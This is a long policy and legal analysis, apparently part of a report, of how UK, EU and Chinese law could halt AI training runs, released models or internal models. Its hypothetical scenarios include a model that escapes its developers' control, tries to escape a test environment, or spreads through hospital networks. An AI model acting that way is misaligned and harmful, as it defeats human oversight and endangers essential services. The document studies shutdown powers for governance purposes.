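The inspection clause the government proposed in October 2026 is part of the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. In early December 2026 the Bill was not yet law, so none of its powers were in force. It began in the Commons on 12 November 2025 and moved to the Lords on 17 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' amendments on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both Houses must agree on the text before the King can approve it.

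The Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as electricity and drinking water, to protect their computer systems. It is meant mainly to guard against hackers, but it would also bring data centres under regulation, and Part 4 would let ministers give companies orders for national security reasons. A group of MPs also tried to add an express power to shut down AI systems, but ministers refused.

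### Data centres as an essential service

Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the new rules would cover data centre buildings and the electricity, cooling and security systems that support them. The rules would also apply to foreign operators that provide data centre services in the UK. A data centre would be covered if its computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs it only for its own use.

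A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt is enough for around 800 chips. Frontier training takes tens of thousands, so any British site that could do it would easily qualify. The threshold is less useful once a model is finished, because running a copy takes far fewer chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, at about three terabytes, would fit in the memory of two servers with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips each, which together draw around 30 kilowatts. A copy of a dangerous model could therefore run in a server room far too small for the Bill to cover. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, proposed dropping the size requirement where Ofcom considers that an incident at a data centre would seriously affect the economy or daily life, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). Ofcom would still need to know that the server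 room mattered.

Operators would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on computer security, would receive the reports. Under the EU's code of practice, developers have between two and 15 days to report. The British duty also covers incidents that have compromised a system but not yet interrupted any service. It could therefore provide an early warning in Case C, where operators have lost control of an internal model. However, the duty applies to the data centre's operator, who may not know what a customer's model is doing.

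### What a Part 4 direction could order

Clause 43 would let the Secretary of State direct a regulated company to do or not do a particular thing. The minister could do so only if they consider that an actual or threatened compromise of a computer system creates a risk to national security, and that the direction is necessary and proportionate. Part 4 does not require an emergency, or a trigger event like the one required by the National Security and Investment Act.

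The Bill as introduced set the maximum penalty for disobedience at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Google, which would probably come under the rules as a cloud company, 10% would be more than €30 billion. But before imposing a penalty, the government would have to notify the company of the breach and then confirm its decision. Officials could inspect the company to check whether it had obeyed. If a company refuses to obey, Part 4 is weaker than emergency regulations because none of these steps disconnects a machine.

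Clause 43 is worded broadly enough for a minister to tell an operator to stop running a model, or to cut power to the machines running it, although it does not mention shutdowns. The operator might object that the Bill exists to keep essential services going and that a data centre is now one of them. That would be a good argument against closing a whole data centre that holds hospital records, but not against disconnecting a single customer whose model was attacking hospitals.

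The requirement that a system be compromised limits the power more. In Case C, a model that had taken over part of a data centre's network would clearly have compromised it. If the model were attacking a hospital from machines that its developer had rented in the normal way, the operator could argue that its own systems were working perfectly. The minister would have to argue that a data centre is no longer secure when an AI model is launching attacks from it. Government amendments made this question more important by requiring the compromised system to be connected with the company that receives the direction.

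A released model (Case B) that teaches people to make a nerve agent may not compromise any computer system. A training run (Case A) that is going to plan does not compromise one either, however dangerous the finished model might be. If thieves tried to steal the unfinished weights, they would threaten the system, and a minister could then order the operator to isolate the cluster from the internet. The developer might still be able to continue training on the isolated cluster.

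### The amendments on risky suppliers

In August 2026 the government proposed to widen Part 4, including by letting ministers stop essential services from buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, 2026). Under the wording tabled for the Lords committee, ministers could forbid or restrict the use of goods or services from a supplier, including a foreign one, or have them removed or disabled, if their use in an important computer system could create a risk to national security (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026).

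This would be useful in Case B. If an American company's AI agent began behaving erratically inside British water companies' systems, a minister could tell all the water companies to disconnect it without giving the American company any order. The developer could keep running the model for everyone else. Ministers would have to consult the customer and the supplier first as far as practicable, unless consultation would harm national security. The amendment requires that a customer have a reasonable period to carry out anything it is told to do, but has no such requirement for things it is told to stop doing, so a ban on using the agent could take effect at once.

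Another amendment would extend clause 43 beyond companies already regulated. Ministers could add any organisation that carries on an essential activity in the UK or provides essential goods or services. Regulations naming the organisation would usually need the approval of both Houses, but in urgent cases they would take effect immediately and lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them. A minister could therefore name an AI developer and give it a direction on the same day, but only if the developer supplied something essential. A company might qualify if hospitals rely on its model, but a laboratory with no customers would not.

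If the regulations lapsed after 28 days, things already done under them would remain valid. A minister might argue that a direction given on the first day therefore stays in force. The developer would reply that clause 43 no longer applies to it, so it no longer has to comply with the direction.

Parliament might know little about these directions. In committee in February, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked whether Parliament would have some way to examine directions that ministers had redacted, and the minister said yes. Spencer raised the matter again two weeks later, after receiving a letter, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (2026).

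### Alex Sobel's new clause 12

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who complained that Britain has no "big red button", proposed one in new clause 12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The clause had 11 other sponsors, including seven Labour MPs and two Conservatives, one of whom was the former science minister George Freeman. MPs debated it on 16 June 2026.

The clause would have allowed ministers to make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys. The Secretary of State could not have ordered a shutdown under the clause until ministers had made those regulations.

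Under the regulations, the minister could act only in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer system has been compromised, that an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, whether or not a person was directing it, and that the compromise poses a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

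The clause covers only emergencies in which a computer system has been compromised, because Sobel had to fit it to a Bill about the security of computer systems. If an AI assistant with millions of British users, running in a data centre in Slough, started to disable hospital computers across the country, all of the conditions would be met. If the same assistant instead gave a terrorist group reliable instructions for spreading a lethal virus, there would be no emergency under the clause, even though many more people might die.

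The wording also requires the compromise to have already happened, so the last-resort power would have been available later than the powers it was supposed to supplement. Clause 43 can apply to a threatened compromise, and the Civil Contingencies Act can apply to an emergency that is about to occur.

The definition of "used or deployed" also leaves out most unreleased models. It covers an AI system only if somebody has made it available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. A model in training (Case A) is available to almost nobody. Ministers could not avoid the problem by ordering the whole data centre to close, because the definition of an emergency also depends on the phrase "used or deployed".

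Case C is less certain. A developer with thousands of British employees might have made an internal model available to enough of them for the clause to apply. If only a small research team could use the model, the minister would have to argue that it became "available" to a hospital by breaking into the hospital's systems. A court would probably reject that argument because it strains the ordinary meaning of the word. The clause might therefore have failed to cover an escaped internal model, even though the risk of such an escape is one of the strongest reasons for wanting a shutdown power.

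### Switches, exercises and the High Court

Under new clause 12, the regulations would have had to make data-centre operators prepare for a shutdown order by installing the equipment needed to obey it, providing secure channels through which the minister could send it, and holding regular exercises. These duties would also have applied to data centres used for training, even though the minister could not have ordered a shutdown because of a model still in training there.

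Ministers cannot rely on the Civil Contingencies Act to ensure that operators have rehearsed a shutdown, because an order given during an emergency comes too late for rehearsal. With the right equipment, an operator might be able to isolate one customer's machines in minutes instead of cutting power to the whole building.

The operator would have had to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another before resuming after a shutdown. The clause set no time limit for the shutdown and no express test of proportionality, although the regulations could have added both. The minister would have had seven days to lay a report before Parliament with the direction and the reasons for it, and would have had to try to arrange a debate in each House. Unlike emergency regulations, the shutdown would not have needed Parliament's approval to continue.

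The enforcement provisions have a gap. Failing to meet the duties on data-centre operators would be a crime, and officials could close the premises or turn off the systems if the minister reasonably believed that an operator had committed it or might be about to. But the listed duties are about preparation and restarting, so an operator that had installed the switch and held every exercise might not break any of them by refusing to use the switch. The list was not exhaustive, so ministers could have closed the gap by including a duty to obey shutdown orders in the regulations.

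If officials turned off the systems, they would have to give the company written reasons as soon as practicable and tell it that it could apply to the High Court. The court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements, add new ones, or order compensation. This right would arise only if officials had stepped in. An operator that obeyed a direction and switched off its own machines would have to bring an ordinary claim for judicial review, so on this point a company that complied would be worse off than one that refused.

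### Why ministers refused

The proposal had little chance without government support. On the same day in June, MPs rejected new clause 13, which would have required a strategy on reliance on foreign technology, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Supporters then raised the shutdown power in the Lords, where ministers refused it again. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, instead suggested a clause giving the AI Security Institute powers to set standards, inspect and enforce.

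The government's position shifted towards investigation during the autumn. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a written statement of 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that frontier AI agents were increasingly able to act on their own. (An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running programs or sending messages, without a person approving each one.) He said the government was considering how the Bill could deal with loss of control, for instance by having organisations report near misses, and would discuss proposals with the operators who would have to carry them out. He also announced work on a plan for responding when agents cause serious harm, including how to contain the risks. The statement did not propose any shutdown power.

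Reasonable arguments support this caution. A system that let one minister turn off Britain's data centres would be a very attractive target for hostile hackers, who could do more damage with it than most AI models could. A mistaken order could interrupt banking and health care for people who had never used the model it was meant to stop. Ministers can also cite existing emergency powers in the Civil Contingencies Act, and will be able to cite clause 43 once the Bill becomes law.

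None of this is a reason for ministers not to require operators to prepare for a shutdown. Operators could install equipment to isolate a customer's machines and practise using it when an official telephones, with no remote switch that could be hacked. The government could have adopted this part of Sobel's clause and left out the rest. Clause 43 is a poor substitute because a minister must first identify a risk to national security from a compromised system, and by then it is too late to start planning exercises.

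### The government's clause on AI agents

The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as helping the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and stop them from happening again. The Lords agreed the clause on 26 October. It deals with the loss of oversight or control of an AI agent, so it is the part of the Bill closest to Case C.

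The powers to inspect AI companies and test their platforms would extend to foreign firms, according to Smith's report. These powers would be a significant change because the AI Security Institute now depends on developers' consent. An inspector with access to the developer's logs might be able to tell within a day or two whether the developer's staff still controlled the agent.

Secondary legislation will set out most of the detail, and the government has promised to consult the industry on it. Until those regulations exist, a company will not know exactly which incidents count or what it must do when inspectors arrive. Consultation alone can take months, so the government is unlikely to have a working inspection power early in 2027 even if the Bill becomes law in December.

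Investigating an agent is also different from stopping it. The announced purpose is to learn from incidents and prevent them from happening again. Regulations could perhaps require a developer to correct a fault before using the agent again, which would amount to a halt order for that agent. If they required an immediate shutdown, the developer would certainly ask a court whether Parliament had authorised this in a clause about understanding incidents, particularly after ministers had refused to include an express shutdown power in the same Bill.

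The safer course would be to use the inspection to collect evidence and another law to give the order. If inspectors found an agent spreading through hospital networks, the technology secretary could sign emergency regulations based on their findings. If they found it inside a regulated data centre, clause 43 might be enough. Either route would be faster than it is today, when the minister might have only a company's assurances as evidence.

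If an agent is running abroad, the most useful thing British officials could do might be to warn the government that can reach it. Telecompaper reports that the UK government also proposed to restrict international sharing of information under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British officials could therefore warn the United States about an American developer's agent but could not warn China about a Chinese developer's agent through this channel, even though only Chinese officials would be able to enter the building where it was running.

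### Access restrictions and a bill against superintelligence

Ministers have also said they are exploring targeted access restrictions. Restricting who can use a model, or which systems it can connect to, would be easier to justify as proportionate than closing a data centre, and customers unconnected to the danger would keep their service. These restrictions would suit Case B, where the harm comes from what users do with a hosted model. In Case C they would work only if they were enforced somewhere the model could not change them, such as at a network connection it could not reconfigure.

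Sobel has put forward a separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and new clause 12 had already listed it among the dangers on which ministers would have to report every six months. A law against superintelligence would suit a halt in Case A much better than a law about compromised computers, because it could treat developing the model as the danger. It would need a test that officials could apply to an unfinished model. A limit on computing power is easy to check, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. A test based on abilities would bring back the argument over forecasts, which makes every other British power hard to use before a model is finished. Sobel is a backbencher, and backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

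## Court challenges to a halt in the EU and the UK

A company that receives a halt order will probably ask a court to annul it and, on the same day, apply for interim relief. Annulment takes months or years, but a judge can grant interim relief within days. In an emergency, interim relief matters more, because even a short suspension of the order could let a developer finish a training run or release a model.

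### The first day in the EU courts

A company can challenge a Commission or Council measure before the General Court in Luxembourg under Article 263 TFEU. It has two months to file, plus ten days' grace. It can argue that the institution lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule (such as the right of reply under the AI Act), infringed EU law or misused its powers. The Commission might object that a "request" under Article 93 of the AI Act is only a recommendation, which nobody can challenge, but that objection would be weak because the Commission can fine a provider for refusing.

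Filing the case does not suspend the order. Judges presume that acts of the EU institutions are lawful and suspend them only exceptionally, as the president of the EU General Court explained in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, wanted to suspend a decision that brought it under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms. An applicant must show both a plausible case and urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The judge can also weigh the competing interests. In very urgent cases, the president can suspend a measure before the other side has replied.

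National courts hear challenges to national orders. A French judge can rule within 48 hours if an order seriously and obviously infringes a fundamental freedom. But when opponents of the TikTok block in New Caledonia used this procedure in May 2024, the judge found no urgency and left the block in place. The Conseil d'État annulled it about ten months later. In Germany, a challenge normally suspends an administrative order. The exceptions include urgent police measures and orders that an authority has declared immediately enforceable, so a halt would almost certainly fall under one of them.

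### Whether a lost training run is irreparable

Judges in Luxembourg seldom treat financial loss as irreparable, because a company can claim the money later. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they make exceptions for losses that would threaten the company's survival before judgment or substantially affect its market share. They take into account the company's size and the group it belongs to.

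A developer renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would lose about $106 million if an order left them idle for 22 days. A subsidiary of Alphabet could not plausibly claim that this loss threatened its survival. An independent start-up with little cash might, but it would have to produce its accounts.

A developer can also resume a paused training run if it has kept its checkpoints. A company could much more easily get a court to suspend an order to delete the weights, since nobody could restore them if the company later won its case.

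The developer's better argument is that a halt would make it lose its market lead. In December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the best public American model, and even a fast-tracked case in the General Court can take longer than that. ByteDance similarly argued that the rules would keep it out of an emerging market while established rivals took over, but the president found no urgency. Earlier in the order, on a different point, the president had asked for "specific and precise information, supported by detailed documentation". A developer would therefore need evidence that particular customers were about to leave and would not come back.

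The developer could also quote the European Commission, which in June 2026 ordered Meta to give rival AI assistants access to WhatsApp during an investigation, to prevent serious and irreparable damage to competition. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted", according to the Law Society Gazette's *Meta's AI rivals must have WhatsApp access* (2026). The Commission would answer that it was protecting a whole market, whereas the developer wants to protect its own position.

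Companies sometimes win at this stage. In 2001 the Commission used an interim power to order IMS Health, a supplier of pharmaceutical sales data, to license its copyrighted system to competitors. The order relied on a disputed legal theory, and the court suspended it within months. Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants?* cites this precedent. An interim order against an AI model under the July 2026 rules would have a similar weakness, because its legal basis is also open to dispute.

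In September 2023, Amazon also won a suspension of a duty to publish information about the advertisements on its store. The Commission appealed to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose vice-president reversed the suspension in March 2024. The vice-president accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm but gave more weight to the public interest in the rules. A developer that proved irreparable harm could lose in the same way if the danger were serious. Amazon still avoided the duty for six months, which is long enough to finish most training runs.

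### The ban on RT France

The closest EU precedent for a sudden order to stop a company's main activity is the ban on RT France, a French television company funded by the Russian state. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Council forbade anyone in the EU to broadcast RT France's content or help others do so. The ban covered cable, satellite, internet providers and apps, and was due to last until 31 July. RT France had no chance to comment beforehand.

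RT France sued and applied for interim relief on 8 March, and the president of the General Court refused the relief on 30 March. *European Court of Justice rejects RT France’s urgent application* (Cabrera Blázquez, 2022) reports that the president considered the harm purely financial and noted that the company had supplied no figures. RT France also argued that silencing a news service would cause irreparable harm in a democracy, but it had not explained how that harm would affect the company itself. The president found that the balance of interests favoured the Council and that RT France could seek compensation if it later won.

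The EU General Court fast-tracked *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022) on its own initiative. Fifteen judges heard the case on 10 June and dismissed it on 27 July, four months and 19 days after RT France had sued. They held that extreme urgency allowed the Council to act without first hearing the company. They added that hearing the company would have changed nothing, since it could not have denied making its broadcasts.

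The judges then examined what the channel had shown between 24 and 27 February and found enough evidence that RT France was justifying the invasion. They concluded that milder measures would not have worked, because banning only certain content was practically impossible for a rolling news channel and a warning banner would have had little effect. They accepted that the ban restricted RT France's business but noted that it was temporary and reversible. The company had warned that it might go into liquidation, but it had not proved that this risk was imminent.

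The ban has proved less temporary than the judgment suggests. The Council had extended it the day before the judgment (Inforrm, 2022). RT France announced in January 2023 that it was closing, after the French authorities froze its bank accounts under further sanctions. In March 2025 the General Court dismissed a challenge by three Dutch internet companies that had to enforce the restrictions (Munch, *ECJ dismisses claims that Council decisions and regulations targeting Russian outlets violate*, 2025). The ban was still in force in July 2026, when the Court of Justice held that it also applied to a free website, however little the site had broadcast (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today applies also*, 2026). That ruling suggests that a similarly worded ban on a released model (Case B) could bind a hobbyist who hosts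 a copy of its weights.

The Council's evidence was public, and it was responding to a war, a subject on which judges give it wide discretion. A government halting an AI model might not have these advantages. Baade (2023) finds the result convincing but thinks it raises fundamental questions about the EU's powers and the rule of law. Those questions would be harder to avoid if the Council used sanctions against a developer with no connection to a hostile state.

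### Charter rights and a forecast of harm

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) and property (Article 17), and a halt would restrict both. Article 11 protects expression, which would help a company that wanted to publish weights more than one still developing an unreleased model. Article 13 states that scientific research shall be free of constraint, and a developer would describe training as research. Under Article 52, a law can limit any of these rights if it respects their essence and the limit is proportionate to a genuine public aim.

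In Case A, where the model is still in training, the court would have to assess a harm that has not happened. The most useful precedent is Pfizer's challenge to the Council's 1998 ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed. The Council feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Pfizer, the manufacturer, pointed out that nobody had proved this and that the EU's own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The General Court upheld the ban in 2002. It held that the EU institutions need not wait for proof, but must base their decision on a scientific assessment and cannot act on a purely hypothetical risk.

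Suppose tests on last week's checkpoint show that a model can already guide a novice through most of the steps of making a virus, and the Council orders a halt to the training run. The halt is a suitable way to prevent the model from learning the remaining steps. The developer would object that the halt achieves nothing because a rival's model will have the same ability in three months. The Council could answer that three months is enough time to prepare defences.

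Necessity is harder to show, because the developer could offer to keep the weights offline, let officials test each checkpoint and delay release. If theft or misuse is the only danger, those measures might be enough, and the court could find a total halt excessive. If the model has also tried to escape from its test environment, continuing the training run is itself dangerous, and those measures look much weaker. An order that paused training for two weeks and required new tests before any extension would be easier to defend than one without an end date.

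Officials would also have to decide how much of their evidence to show the company. In 2013 the Commission blocked the delivery company UPS from buying its competitor TNT. It had used an economic model to forecast the effect on prices but did not show UPS the model's final version, and the General Court annulled the decision for that reason in 2017. Officials would need to make a similar disclosure if they relied on a forecast of what an AI model will be able to do after another month of training.

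Much of the evidence in Case A would come from the developer's own tests, so there would be no reason to hide it from the company. A government might, however, want to withhold intelligence about thieves or a terrorist group. Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy, and in the second *Kadi* case (2013) the Court of Justice required the authorities to support at least one of their reasons with evidence that judges could examine. The General Court can consider secret security material, but the company normally receives at least a summary. If a government refuses to show the material to the judges, they must decide without it.

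### Judicial review in the UK

In England and Wales the company would apply to the High Court for judicial review. It could argue that the minister had no power to make the order, followed an unfair procedure or acted irrationally. It could also rely on the Human Rights Act 1998, which makes it unlawful for ministers to breach Convention rights, including the right to property in Article 1 of the First Protocol.

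The company normally has up to three months to sue, but only 28 days for most decisions under the National Security and Investment Act. Suing does not suspend the order. A duty judge can hear an urgent application to suspend it the same night, and will ask whether there is a serious issue to decide and which side would suffer more from a wrong interim decision. The judge will give heavy weight to the public interest in enforcing a minister's order.

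If some evidence is secret, the Justice and Security Act 2013 allows a closed hearing, in which the judge sees all the evidence but the company and its lawyers have to leave. A security-cleared "special advocate" represents the company's interests but generally cannot discuss the secret material with it, so the company could lose because of evidence it has never seen.

British judges have nevertheless struck down a national security measure against a single company. In 2009 the Treasury forbade the British financial sector to deal with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order in 2013 because the Treasury had given the bank no chance to respond beforehand and had not justified singling it out when other Iranian banks posed much the same risk. A minister who halted one developer while its competitors trained equally capable models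 would face the same objection to singling out one company.

### L1T FM, FTDI and Shvidler

The government has won more recent cases. In December 2022 ministers used the National Security and Investment Act to order L1T FM Holdings to sell Upp, a small company building a fibre broadband network in East Anglia. L1T FM belongs to LetterOne, a Luxembourg investment group whose founders include Russian businessmen under sanctions. The High Court rejected L1T FM's challenge almost two years after the order, in *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2024). By then the company had sold Upp. Greenwoods' *What happened in the first judicial review of the NSI Act?* says the judgment confirms that ministers have broad discretion over national security risks.

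The second case concerned interim relief. FTDI Holding, owned by Chinese funds, bought 80.2% of the British chip designer Future Technology Devices International in December 2021. Ministers called in the deal almost two years later and ordered FTDI Holding to sell its stake on 5 November 2024, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Court Confirms High Bar to Challenging Government’s FDI Decisions*. They feared that British technology would move to China. FTDI Holding asked the High Court to suspend the order because it could not easily recover the shares once sold. The court refused in February 2025, holding that "the interests of national security must prevail", according to Capacity's *High court orders Chinese firm to sell majority stake*. As in RT France, the court instead offered a fast hearing, which took place that April.

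FTDI Holding lost the full case on 25 July 2025. The judges accepted that the government had made a procedural error but did not invalidate the order (Zar, *Procedural flaw under the National Security and Investment Act regime insufficient*). English judges must usually refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been the same without the error. This rule would help officials defend a halt order drafted overnight, when mistakes are likely.

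Four days later the Supreme Court ruled in the case of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman born in the Soviet Union. The government had frozen his assets in March 2022 because of his links to the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich and his past role as a director of Evraz, a steel and mining company. Shvidler argued that freezing his assets could not influence the war. The judges upheld the freeze by four votes to one. They assessed its proportionality for themselves but gave ministers wide latitude on foreign policy and national security, and accepted that a measure's contribution to a wider programme of sanctions can justify it. Lord Leggatt dissented because he thought the government had not justified such a severe restriction on a citizen's liberty.

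A minister could use the majority's reasoning to answer a developer who argues that stopping one training run is pointless while others continue. That answer would be strongest if the minister were also acting against the other runs, or negotiating with the governments that could.

### Striking down emergency regulations

Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act can change an Act of Parliament, but section 30 treats them as secondary legislation under the Human Rights Act. Courts can therefore quash the regulations for breaching Convention rights, whereas they can only declare an Act of Parliament incompatible with those rights. Courts could also quash the regulations if there was no emergency as the Civil Contingencies Act defines it, if the need was not urgent or if the measures were excessive. Section 22 helps protect this review by requiring ministers to have regard to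 the importance of keeping Parliament and the higher courts able to deal with challenges.

Judges showed considerable restraint in reviewing pandemic rules made under other laws. The Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to the English lockdown in December 2020. But in March 2021 a Scottish judge ruled that closing all places of worship was disproportionate, about ten weeks after ministers imposed the rule. Emergency regulations last 30 days at most, so they would probably expire before a full judgment, and the interim hearing would in practice decide whether the halt stayed in force.

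Parliament can also restore a halt that judges have struck down. On 27 January 2010 the Supreme Court quashed an order freezing the assets of terrorism suspects because ministers had exceeded their powers, and it refused to delay the effect of its ruling. On 10 February Parliament passed a temporary Act restoring the freezes. A model could escape or finish training during a two-week gap, so a careful government would have a short bill ready before the hearing.

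### Compensation

LetterOne argued in the Court of Appeal that the state had breached its property rights by forcing a sale without compensation, but it lost (*L1T FM Holdings Limited -v- Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster*, 2025). LexisNexis concludes that owners are unlikely to receive more than the price they get in a forced sale. That amount need only bear a reasonable relationship to the asset's value.

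A developer under a halt order would keep its chips and weights but would not receive a sale price. Human rights law often allows a state to restrict how an owner uses property without paying compensation, so the developer would probably recover little if the order was lawful. If the order was unlawful, the state could owe very large damages. Bank Mellat sued the UK government for more than £1 billion, and the government settled in 2019 for an undisclosed sum.

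Compensation is harder to get under EU law, even for companies that win their challenge. The company must prove a sufficiently serious breach, actual damage and a direct causal link between them. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion after the court annulled the ban on its merger, and received nothing. One reason, according to Lawyers Week's *CJEU*, was that UPS had abandoned the deal as soon as the Commission announced the ban, which broke the causal link. A developer that scrapped its project on the day of a halt order might lose its claim for the same reason, so its lawyers would advise it to keep the checkpoints and stay ready to resume.

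The EU courts in Luxembourg refuse interim relief when the harm can be compensated later, even though the company may find that compensation very hard to obtain. This is unfair to a developer that officials have halted by mistake. A government could reduce the unfairness, and make its order easier to defend as proportionate, by promising compensation from the start.

### How likely judges are to block a halt

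A judge would be very unlikely to suspend a halt in the first weeks if a released model were causing serious harm (Case B) or an internal model were outside its operators' control (Case C). IMS Health and Amazon did obtain interim relief, but courts refused it to RT France, ByteDance and FTDI Holding, whose cases had much less at stake than a model attacking hospitals. In Case C, the developer might not even want the halt suspended.

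Governments lose more often at the final judgment, which usually comes too late to affect an emergency. Bank Mellat waited more than three and a half years for its judgment. In June 2026 the General Court ruled that Facebook Marketplace should not have been subject to the Digital Markets Act, according to The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026). The ruling came nearly three years after the Commission's decision. A successful challenge may not end a measure immediately. When the General Court annulled the Commission's supervisory fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in September 2025, the companies still had to pay while the Commission corrected its rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU General Court grants European Commission one year to review supervisory fee*. Since 2022, English judges have been able to delay the effect of a quashing order.

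Courts would probably defer less to a halt in Case A than this record suggests. RT France, L1T FM, FTDI and Shvidler all involved links to Russia or China, and judges readily accept that ministers know more than they do about hostile states. They would have less reason to defer to a minister's forecast about a model that Mistral or Google DeepMind was training, especially if the company's own scientists disagreed. A government would be in the weakest position if it stretched an unsuitable law to cover the training run, because judges defer to ministers on how serious a danger is but decide for themselves what a statute allows.

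## Chinese laws for stopping AI services and companies

Chinese officials have clear legal powers to close an AI service that the public uses. Their powers over a model in training (Case A) or one that its developer uses only internally (Case C) are less certain, much as in Europe. They can often avoid the legal question by calling a company's managers to a regulatory interview. But to issue an order that they can publish, or enforce against a company that resists, they need a law that covers the case.

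### Services offered to the public

The CAC and six other state bodies issued the main rules for chatbots and similar services in July 2023. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as any popular chatbot could. The provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. In practice the filing works much like a licence, so officials can stop a launch by not accepting it. Local regulators have also acted against services that launched without filing, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*.

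The assessment is a poor test for catastrophic danger. The current national standard lists 31 risks, in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Under a February 2024 draft, developers would also have had to watch for models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. A chatbot could therefore pass the assessment without anyone testing whether it can help build a weapon.

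If a released model (Case B) proves dangerous, officials can suspend the service under Article 21. They must first check whether national laws such as the Cybersecurity Law set a penalty. If those laws set none, officials can order the provider to correct the fault, and suspend the service if the provider refuses or the circumstances are serious. They would have little trouble finding a breach, because Article 4 forbids content that endangers national security. In the EU, by contrast, a dangerous chatbot may break none of the current rules for AI systems.

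A company can normally demand a hearing before officials suspend its business as a penalty. It has five working days to ask for one, and officials must then give it at least seven working days' notice of the date. Article 20 lets the CAC tell the relevant Chinese bodies to block access to a foreign service. Neither article clearly covers publishing weights, because a company that only offers a file for download is not generating content for anyone.

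### Research, internal use and training runs

The 2023 measures do not apply to companies, universities and other organisations that develop or use generative AI but have not offered it to the public in mainland China. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this exemption as covering research and internal applications. A Chinese developer that serves only foreign customers also appears to be exempt.

The EU's AI Act likewise excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so neither set of rules helps much in Case A. The Chinese exclusion is clearer in Case C because it covers use of the technology as well as development, whereas European lawyers could argue that an internal model is on the market if it keeps a commercial product running.

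The exclusion covers organisations that have not provided a public service. It makes more sense to apply it to each service separately than to a whole company, because Article 2 begins by limiting the measures to the use of AI to provide services to the public. But Chinese officials could read the exclusion literally and argue that Moonshot and ByteDance have lost it for all their research, since both have provided a public service. Article 7 requires providers to use lawful data in pre-training, and inspectors can later ask where the data came from, but the article does not let them pause the training.

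Neither the measures' 24 articles nor the Cybersecurity Law requires developers to report a training run. China has no equivalent of the notice that the AI Act requires when a model will pass 10^25 operations. The closest rule is a trial guideline on ethics reviews, which ten departments issued in April 2026. According to the University of Turku, AI organisations must set up ethics committees, and government departments arrange expert reviews of high-risk activities, including those involving systems that can influence public opinion or make their own decisions where safety is critical. Officials might learn about a project from an expert review before its release, but the need for a review depends on the system's likely use, not the amount of computing power. A developer could say that its unfinished general-purpose model does not yet have a particular use.

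### Networks and data

The Cybersecurity Law has no exclusion for research. Its definition of a network, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), includes any system of computers that stores or processes information under certain rules. A training cluster is therefore a network, and the developer or data-centre company that runs it is a network operator. The Library of Congress's *China* (2026) notes that amendments in force since 1 January 2026 raised fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added an article on AI. That article provides for state support for AI research and stronger risk monitoring, but does not create a power to stop a model.

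Article 57 is more useful in Case C. When a cybersecurity incident occurs, officials must require network operators to take technical and other necessary measures to remove the danger and stop the harm from spreading. If a model had broken into other computers, disconnecting it would clearly be such a measure. Officials should also learn of the incident quickly, because CAC rules in force since November 2025 require most operators to report a relatively serious incident within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report it within one hour. Both limits are much shorter than those in the EU's code of practice.

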